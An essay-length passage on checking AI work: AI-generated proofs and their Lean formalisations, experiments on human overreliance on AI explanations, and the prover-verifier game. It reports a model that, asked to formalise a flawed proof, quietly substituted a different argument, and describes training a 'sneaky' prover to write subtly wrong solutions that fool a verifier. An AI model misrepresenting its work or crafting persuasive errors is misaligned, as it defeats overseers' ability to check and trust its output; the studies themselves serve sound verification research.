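A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a very different proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had spent 12 years writing without AI. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese news report, the plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford and spend another year refining the draft and showing it to experts. Brian Conrad, another Stanford mathematician, had already studied it for months and given a lot of feedback.

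The report also outlines Masullo's strategy. André Weil's formula relates a sum over primes to a sum over the zeros of the zeta function. In 1998 Alain Connes obtained a related formula for any finite set of primes, and Masullo tried to extend it to all primes. He argued that, under an unusually coarse measure of how close two functions are, only zeros in a narrow strip next to the line with real part 1/2 appear in the formula. He then made the strip arbitrarily narrow and concluded that no zeros lie off the line.

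About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, found with the help of different AI models. Such problems can sometimes be fixed, as they were in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the speed is striking, given how long an expert had already spent with the draft. It also supports Christiano's view that AI can make checking easier by pointing out flaws for people to confirm. A number theorist can judge an objection by reading the disputed passage, without having to trust the model.

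That day, nobody could have explained the idea behind Alpöge's proof even as well as the paragraph above explains Masullo's strategy. Readers could follow Masullo's argument without knowing whether it worked, whereas they knew that Alpöge's proof worked but still had to look for the argument in it.

### When the formal proof differs from the paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning that some quantity such as its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid. It released a paper and a Lean version of the proof together, and many readers naturally took the Lean version as confirmation of the paper.

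Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this is a mistake. They start with a small example. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*^3 − *x*^2 − *x* + 1.

The claim is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that begins with the factorisation *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)^2 and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The next step is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1.

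They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof based on the correct factorisation,

*p*(*x*) = (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)^2.

Here the first factor is nonnegative when *x* is at least −1, and the second is a square, so the claim is true. Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would have concluded that the original argument was right, although both of its steps were wrong.

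The same thing can happen to a correct argument. In another case, the researchers supplied a valid proof about matrices, and the model replaced it with a shorter valid proof that skipped the main step. This is expected when a model's only goal is to get a proof accepted. It revises the Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel doesn't check the written argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

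Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof. One concerns an equation on a doughnut-shaped surface, in which a known function *F* describes how fast an unknown function φ changes in a fixed direction. Write *S*(*F*, *m*) for the largest size that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches. The paper claims that

*S*(φ, *m*) ≤ *C* × *S*(*F*, *m* + 4),

where *C* depends on *m* but not on *F*. The closest result in the Lean code has *m* + 5 in place of *m* + 4. To control the solution, it needs information about five extra derivatives of *F*, while the paper claims that four are enough.

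These numbers come from treating *F* as a sum of waves. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave of frequency *k* by a factor of about *k*. A limit on four extra derivatives shrinks that wave by a factor of about *k*^4, which leaves 1/*k*^3. On a surface there are about *k* different waves with a frequency near *k*, so together they contribute about 1/*k*^2, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. With three extra derivatives they would contribute about 1/*k*, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. Four is therefore just enough for this method, and the Lean proof uses five.

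By this count the paper's estimate looks right. The weaker estimate doesn't affect the main theorem, since Lean accepted the whole proof with it. But Lean did not check the paper's estimate, so a mathematician who borrowed it for another problem, believing that a computer had verified it, would be relying on an unrefereed claim. The formal proof differs more from the paper on an estimate involving pressure, where it uses a different argument and reaches a bound that is hard to compare with the paper's.

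Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that Lean shows the theorem to be true. They object to treating the Lean check as a substitute for reviewing the paper. They also argue that translating a mathematical text faithfully is extremely hard in general, because resolving its ambiguities can be even harder than deciding whether a program halts. As with the halting problem, the general difficulty is less of an obstacle in practice. A careful translator can ask the author what an ambiguous sentence means, or refuse to translate it.

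Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no written proof, but anyone who tries to explain the code will face it again. Rubinstein, working with several AI models, has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims in traditional language, none of which it fully proves, and identifies what it takes from the Lean code. Readers still have to check that the guide describes the argument in the code, because Lean checked only the code. The guide lists what it leaves unproved, so readers can at least see where they are relying on Lean.

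### Experts as referees

Checking whether a written AI proof is correct requires referees, and the First Proof project has organised them on a small scale. Tao (2026) summarises the project's second batch in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. Four AI systems attempted the problems using models publicly available in late May 2026, and experts refereed the results for correctness and quality of writing. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that the experts considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. The systems used tens to hundreds of dollars of computing per problem.

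Someone with access to only one of the four systems might have got fewer than seven good solutions, and would still have had to identify them. The contributors also had their own solutions already, which nobody has for an open problem. The project used the experts' verdicts as its measure of correctness, so it can't show how often they would accept a persuasive wrong proof. This level of care is possible for a batch of ten problems, but AI systems can now produce proofs much faster than experts can referee them.

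Terence Tao thinks mathematicians will have to be clearer about what they want from a proof. He describes five stages. The first three are generating a proof, verifying it and communicating it clearly. In the fourth, other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use its ideas in their own work. In the fifth, the result becomes part of the standard theory, often with a better proof. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, but the last two depend on people and remain slow.

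The results of 20 November had reached different points in this sequence. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three of them from most to least "digested", with the Riemann proof last. The first, a proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was readable and also had a Lean version. The second, a new proof of blow-up for Navier–Stokes, this time without an outside force, had a clear general strategy but still needed a properly written paper.

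Better writing by AI will help with the third stage, but Tao also warns that a proof can be "too slickly written". When people write a proof, they usually leave signs of where it was hard, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have obviously rewritten several times. Readers can see from these where to slow down. If an AI makes every step equally smooth, the proof becomes easier to read but harder to learn from. As a young man, Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling angrily through his papers.

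Tao is mainly concerned with learning, but the warning applies to checking too. A referee with limited time looks hardest at the steps where the author seems to have had trouble, because mistakes are most likely there. Smooth writing hides the signs of trouble as much in a wrong proof as in a right one. Nobody appears to have tested how large the effect is.

### Is certainty enough?

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a formal proof nobody understands has not really solved a problem. They distinguish two notions of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. In the other sense, it is an intelligible argument that gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and build on. In the past, proofs were almost always both, because nobody could write a very long valid proof without first understanding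 why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a valid chain of steps without an intelligible argument.

De Toffoli and Duede, writing about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, think a genuine proof has to be both intelligible and free of gaps. They say an intelligible argument with gaps can also hold a field back, because others can't rely on the result and get little credit for completing it. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they apply similar reasoning to Alpöge's result and add that mathematicians value proofs for giving reasons that don't rest on testimony. In principle, a reader can check a proof without trusting anybody.

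This last point is less damaging to the Riemann proof than it seems, because someone who runs several kernels on the code doesn't have to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. She does have to trust the kernels and her computer, but reading a 500-page proof on paper would require her to trust her own attention, which is less reliable.

The claim about understanding is harder to answer. In the riddle about Paul and Linda, people who followed the argument could then use it on a new problem, but running a kernel doesn't give anyone that ability. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". Whether a problem is "solved" before anyone understands the proof is partly a matter of definition, but the institute evidently hoped for both certitude and understanding.

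Other mathematicians give more weight to certainty. Hales writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". On his view, a proof that no one can read still gives the rest of the world what it most needs from mathematics, though he doesn't say that understanding is worthless. His experience with the referees of his Kepler proof lends some support to this view.

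Certainty is enough for someone who only wants to use the result. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis or the version for Dirichlet *L*-functions, and these now hold without the condition. One of them improves the test for prime numbers that picks smaller numbers at random. In 1990 Eric Bach showed that, if the hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions is true, every number *n* that is not prime fails the test for some pick below 2(ln *n*)^2. Trying every pick below that limit, about 950,000 for a number with 300 digits, therefore leaves no chance of error. In practice a few dozen random picks are much quicker and almost as safe, but anyone who wants the guarantee can now have it without understanding Alpöge's proof.

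Someone who hopes to prove a similar hypothesis for other functions, however, needs to know which ideas made the proof work and whether they depend on special features of the functions it covers. By late November, number theorists had only begun to extract those ideas from the code.

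## Advice from an AI with an explanation attached: mazes, facts and diagnoses

An AI recommends one of four exits from a large maze and draws a path to it. Anyone can follow the line, and if it never crosses a wall, it leads to that exit. The path is a certificate, like the factors of a large number. If the AI instead lists what influenced its choice, such as the direction of the corridors near the start, the list might accurately describe how the AI works, but the user can't use it to check whether the exit is the right one.

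Most advice from AI systems comes with reasons that are more like the list than the path, and the user has to decide how much to trust them. Accepting wrong advice is called *overreliance*, and the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, can be just as harmful.

### Explanations that allow a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. The paper tries to explain a long series of disappointing experiments. Researchers had hoped that explanations would show people when to overrule an AI, so that the two together would do better than either alone, but this *complementary performance* was rarely achieved.

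Their survey covers 29 tasks from published experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those 24, people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. They did do better in the other three, but also when the AI gave only its recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. In the remaining five tasks, including a maze, the explanation let people verify the answer, and people and AI together outperformed either alone in all five.

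The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes and on a judgement about which explanations allowed verification. Two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, yet Fok and Weld classified them differently. People could question the AI in only one of them, which may justify the difference, but a sceptic could suspect that knowing the results made the classification easier.

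Their example of a film review shows why highlighting the influential words is usually not enough. The reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. An AI calls the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so they make the wrong answer look reasonable, and the reader has to read the whole review to find the mistake. An explanation can also be bad when the answer is right. A reader who notices this may reject the right answer, and even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem herself.

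Fok and Weld think most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Some tasks involve predicting events that have not happened yet. For example, two people with identical loan applications may get the same prediction, but one may repay while the other defaults. No explanation available when the bank decides could let it confirm both outcomes.

Even in a maze, a user can check only some of an AI's claims. If the suggested path crosses a wall, the user can see that the path is bad, but not that the exit is unreachable. A path to one exit also doesn't show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. It would, but in a maze with loops the user would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

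When a check is cheap and reliable, even a poor adviser is useful. In another of their examples, a person who gets 80% of answers right alone works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she takes those answers and solves the rest herself, and her expected accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

Without the check, she would do best to ignore this AI completely.

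### Making the check easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to test whether people check more when checking takes less effort. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit out of four 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone found it in pilot studies. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so participants could in principle catch every mistake.

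In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the path. The path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Following the path saves a lot of work in a large maze but little in a small one, which people can solve almost as easily.

The second experiment replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contain the same information, but the reader has to match each word to a square. People accepted more wrong exits with the directions than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation, which suggests that a certificate is of little use if people find it too tedious to check.

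The researchers then tried the opposite extreme, turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. But each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so a low rate of overreliance could have gone undetected. The colour also spared them most of the checking. An AI that could reliably mark where its own path broke the rules would presumably not have recommended that exit.

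Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In simple terms, a check is worth making when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *s* is the chance that the check puts this right, *L* is the cost of a mistake and *c* is the cost of the check. The fourth experiment varied *L* by paying 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. If the advice is wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check is worth an average of 0.2 cents at the lower rate and ten cents at the higher one. People relied on wrong advice less when the bonus was higher.

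In a final experiment, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for written directions. The difference was less than two cents, since 100 credits were worth ten cents, but it shows that people noticed which explanation saved them work.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case for checking an AI's explanation, because any path to a wrong exit must contain a mistake. But when an AI answers a question of fact wrongly, the reader may find nothing wrong with its explanation.

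### Fact-checking with ChatGPT in 2023

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool others. People with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who read ten passages from Wikipedia were right 73% of the time and took about two and a half minutes per claim. Those who read an explanation by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, were right 74% of the time and took one minute per claim.

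This gain came only from the claims ChatGPT got right. Readers of its explanations judged 87% of those claims correctly. When ChatGPT was wrong, they judged only 35% correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no help. So they accepted 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.3. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, and by Bayes' rule a reader's agreement would raise the chance that a verdict was right only to about 83%. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading the explanations would have scored 78%, slightly better than the people who read them.

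One false claim was that Joe Torre, who managed the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. He ranks fifth. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue for the claim, it wrote that he ranks third and cited evidence from Wikipedia. The argument has no gap in its reasoning, so a reader has to know the rankings already, look them up or take ChatGPT's word for it.

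People who did reject a wrong explanation often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT wrongly denied that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Such contradictions accounted for about 41% of the cases in which people who had only the explanation rejected a wrong verdict.

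The researchers tried two remedies. One group saw an argument for each side, which raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. This group told right from wrong about as well as people who read the Wikipedia passages. Another group saw the passages and the explanation together. They were right on 43% of the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, which was not clearly better than with the explanation alone, and they took 2.7 minutes per claim. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

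### Explanations and sources in later experiments

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. ChatGPT began with a wrong answer in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and answered correctly.

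The main experiment gave 308 people eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. The researchers had prepared its answers with GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity, and showed them alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. An explanation raised participants' agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong ones from 78% to 83%. Sources also raised agreement with right answers, to 73%, but lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%.

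Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes" but then put the country's population at 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

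Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found people much better at telling good advice from bad. Their 208 participants each judged eight verdicts by an AI on claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never produce as much energy as it took to build. Beside each verdict were two documents that people could open without leaving the page. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. They could either use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. The three experiments compare as follows:

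| What people saw | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: explanation | 87% | 65% | 1.34 |
| Si and colleagues: explanation and passages | 87% | 57% | 1.53 |
| Kim and colleagues: answer alone | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.94 |
| Kim and colleagues: sources | 73% | 68% | 1.08 |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 1.04 |
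| Warren and colleagues: documents | 73% | 36% | 2.05 |
| Warren and colleagues: documents and explanation of verdict | 76% | 39% | 1.93 |
| Warren and colleagues: documents and explanation of certainty | 71% | 32% | 2.22 |

A ratio of 1 means that a person's agreement is no evidence of whether the advice is right. The ratios in Kim and colleagues' experiment are close to 1 partly because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. Wrong answers seemed more plausible than right ones even without an explanation. Unsure people were similarly easy to mislead in the pooled experiments on persuasion by language models.

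The higher ratios in the 2026 experiment don't prove that the documents made the difference, because every group had them. Participants could also avoid accepting the advice by asking for more research, without having to say that the AI was wrong. But the explanations clearly added little once people had the evidence, since the three groups did not differ detectably in how much they relied on right or wrong advice.

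None of these experiments used a model close to the best ones available in late 2026. Warren and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, so that others could repeat the work. A stronger model would be wrong less often, but its wrong explanations might contain fewer contradictions for people to notice, so people could accept a larger share of its wrong advice.

Fok and Weld think that accepting wrong advice can be the right decision. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on a question it gets wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance. Fok and Weld propose judging people instead by whether they defer to whichever party is more likely to be right. This is fair to the user, who can't know the outcome in advance. However, she is then trusting the AI's testimony because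 of its record, and the explanation plays no part in her decision.

### Doctors and a biased model

Doctors' medical knowledge might help them notice when an AI's reasons make no medical sense. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each participant decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure.

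On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built models with a deliberate bias, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Predictions from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

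The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased models, these were irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who thought about the highlighted bones should have realised that they are not evidence of pneumonia.

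This is a hard case for anyone who hopes explanations will at least expose a bad model. Fok and Weld acknowledge that they sometimes can, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung. The biased models made similar mistakes, but the explanations still gave no clear protection. One reason may be that doctors have to interpret a highlight. It shows which part of the image the model used but not what the model inferred from it, and a busy doctor can assume the model detected something she missed. Even a doctor who distrusts the highlight learns only that the model's reason is bad. The patient may still have pneumonia, so she has to make the diagnosis herself.

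Highlights also added little when the AI was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the prediction came with a map of the areas that influenced it. The last improvement was not statistically significant.

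### Screening proposals that have no answer key

Whether a start-up's idea deserves funding is partly a matter of judgement, whereas a diagnosis is usually right or wrong. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied how explanations affect funding decisions in a real competition, MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. In the first round, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers decided which of 48 proposals were good enough to go further. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw its reasons.

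Screeners who had any help from GPT-4 were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who had none. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a point of fact, giving reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. But they followed recommendations that were a matter of opinion 12 percentage points more often if GPT-4 gave reasons. Experts responded in much the same way as other screeners.

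So the explanations had the most influence where the screeners were least able to check them. Screeners could check a point of fact against the proposal, with or without GPT-4's reasons, but on a matter of opinion they had nothing to look up, and a fluent argument could sway them. That would be reasonable if the arguments drew attention to real weaknesses that the screeners had overlooked, but a later analysis by the same team suggests that they did not do so often enough to help. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that both groups with AI help did better than people working alone, but that the reasons brought no further gain in quality. They also found signs that the reasons led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

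The researchers also tracked mouse movements. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a point of fact, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with reasons. This suggests that they were examining the advice, but not that they were right to overrule it. They may have first decided to disagree and then looked for grounds to do so.

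### Right advice with wrong reasons

All of these studies count it as a success when someone accepts correct advice, even if the explanation is wrong. Suppose an AI correctly identifies a bird as a wren but says you can tell by its long tail, when wrens have short tails. A birdwatcher who believes the explanation could misidentify the next wren he sees.

Philipp Spitzer and colleagues studied this kind of harm in *Don't Be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people. Some received correct AI advice accompanied by incorrect explanations. They learned faulty ways of doing the task from the explanations and did worse when they later worked without the AI. Incorrect explanations also lowered performance while the AI was helping.

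When an AI gives a good answer with a bad explanation, someone who only wants the answer can ignore the explanation if she has another reason to trust the answer. A student or trainee doctor can't, because she is supposed to learn from the explanation. Few studies of AI advice follow up by giving people new problems, as the researchers did with the riddle about Paul and Linda, so most could easily miss the harm to learners.

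### Why people skip checks they could make

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that included sources. Questions took about a minute longer when people opened a source, and everyone received $3.75 regardless of how many they got right, so it is not surprising that most people opened none.

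When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open any. The people who checked may also have been more careful in other ways. But they still accepted almost two thirds of the wrong answers, so skipping the check is only part of the problem.

In the 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues, by contrast, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. People were probably more inclined to look because the documents were one click away, on the same page, and because the task was to decide whether to rely on the AI. Participants who trusted the AI less also reported using the evidence more, though the link was fairly weak.

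Explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Kim and colleagues found a similar drop in how many people wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question. When Theta gave only an answer, 71% wanted to ask one if the answer was right and 65% if it was wrong. When Theta added an explanation, 28% did in both cases. People were also more confident in their own answers after reading an explanation, whether or not it was right. They may have mistaken following the explanation for knowing that it was true, much as people overrate how well they understand a zip or a flush toilet.

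Designers can make people slow down, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in earlier research such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject correct advice more often. Making the check easier is better when possible, because it helps people reject wrong advice without becoming suspicious of all advice.

As AI makes fewer mistakes, it becomes harder to keep the people who check its answers alert. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on this problem. Suppose a check takes one minute and never misses a mistake. If the AI is wrong once in 20 answers, a reviewer finds a mistake for every 20 minutes of work. If it is wrong once in 1,000, she finds one for every 17 hours or so, and her employer has to pay her more to stay attentive. The researchers argue that some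 organisations may sensibly accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Airports have long had the same difficulty with baggage screening, and many X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a weapon to an ordinary bag. This keeps screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss.

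## School mathematics solutions trained to be right, to be checkable or to persuade

What developers reward during training partly determines how easily people can check a language model's explanations. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds that score well. Nothing keeps the explanation readable if the score depends only on the final answer. If the score depends on people's approval, the model may learn to make wrong answers look right.

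Two studies from 2024 tested these possibilities on models much weaker than those of late 2026. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) also tried rewarding solutions that a much smaller model could check. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 family and short word problems from school mathematics. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45.

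### Rewarding only the right answer

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, it became much better at solving the problems. But its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Eventually they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where a check is most useful. The training had made the solutions less *legible*, meaning that checkers could not judge them as easily or accurately.

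### A game between a large model and a small one

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. The prover is a large model. The verifier is a small model whose initial training took about a thousandth as much computing. Given a problem and a solution, it scores how likely the answer is to be right.

The prover's instructions give it one of two roles. In the *helpful* role, it earns a reward for right answers that convince the verifier, and in the *sneaky* role, for wrong answers that do. The sneaky instructions call for a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid.

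Write *h*(*x*) for the helpful prover's solution to a problem *x*, and *v*(*x*, *z*) for the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution *z*. The formal conditions are:

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, *h*(*x*) gives the right answer and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover *s* of the same kind and every problem *x*, if *s*(*x*) gives a wrong answer, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

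"Right" refers only to the final number, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as right.

In the game, the verifier loses points for misjudging solutions, and helpful and sneaky solutions count equally. The prover always gets a higher reward for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, the reward rises with the verifier's score. The verifier first commits to a way of scoring that takes into account that the prover will then choose the response with the highest reward. The result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium* if neither side could gain by changing its strategy.

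Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the verifier and the helpful prover are part of such an equilibrium. If both conditions hold, the helpful prover already earns the highest possible reward, the verifier makes no mistakes, and the sneaky prover can't gain by switching because every wrong solution scores 0.

Suppose the players are at an equilibrium. A perfect verifier is possible in the theory, so the verifier must make no mistakes on the solutions it receives. If the helpful prover answered a problem wrongly, it could earn more by answering correctly. If any wrong solution could score above 0, the sneaky prover would use it or a more convincing one, and the verifier would make a mistake. Both cases contradict the equilibrium, so the check is complete and sound.

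The theorem assumes that the prover can produce any possible solution, which real models can't, and training may never reach an equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the explanations are useful. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would satisfy both conditions even if the prover wrote only a number. In the experiment, the explanations matter because the verifier is too weak to solve the problems reliably by itself.

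### Rounds of training

In each round of training, the researchers first trained a fresh copy of the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a fresh copy of the prover against that verifier. Any trick that fooled the verifier in one round became training data for the next, so the sneaky prover had to find a new one.

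The most effective reward depended first on whether a solution convinced the verifier. Solutions that the verifier scored below the average for other attempts at the same problem in the same role earned −1, whether they were right or wrong. A helpful solution that scored 0.8 above that average earned 0.8 if it was right and −0.8 if it was wrong. For a sneaky solution, the signs were reversed.

A reward that put each prover's role first, as the theory requires, worked less well. The researchers suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise sneaky solutions without learning to find mistakes. Even a very small model could tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout that training.

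The sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one that fooled the verifier was a rambling discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one was for a problem about two flatmates who split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, where a gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. Its only error was to give 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the paint needed from three gallons to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

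The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack it, and these provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps, though a longer or different attack might have.

Much smaller and much larger verifiers worked badly. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father turned the ages into dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the answers were accurate but the solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier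 similar to itself. They could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

### What people could judge in 45 seconds

The researchers hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. In their main test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements under a 45-second limit, without calculators or scratch paper. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. An adult with a few minutes could solve most of these problems, so the time limit served to simulate problems that are too hard for the checker.

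People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were as legible as the original model's, and many more of them were right. But accuracy rose only about half as much as it did when training rewarded right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for right answers.

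Giving up accuracy for legibility is worthwhile only if the user can check answers well enough. If she trusts every answer from the more accurate model, she is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. The more legible model is right 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. For the answers she accepts from it to be as reliable, she must be at least 4/1.5, or about 2.7, times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. No group did this in the three experiments on factual questions compared in the previous section. She also needs another way to solve the problems whose answers she rejects.

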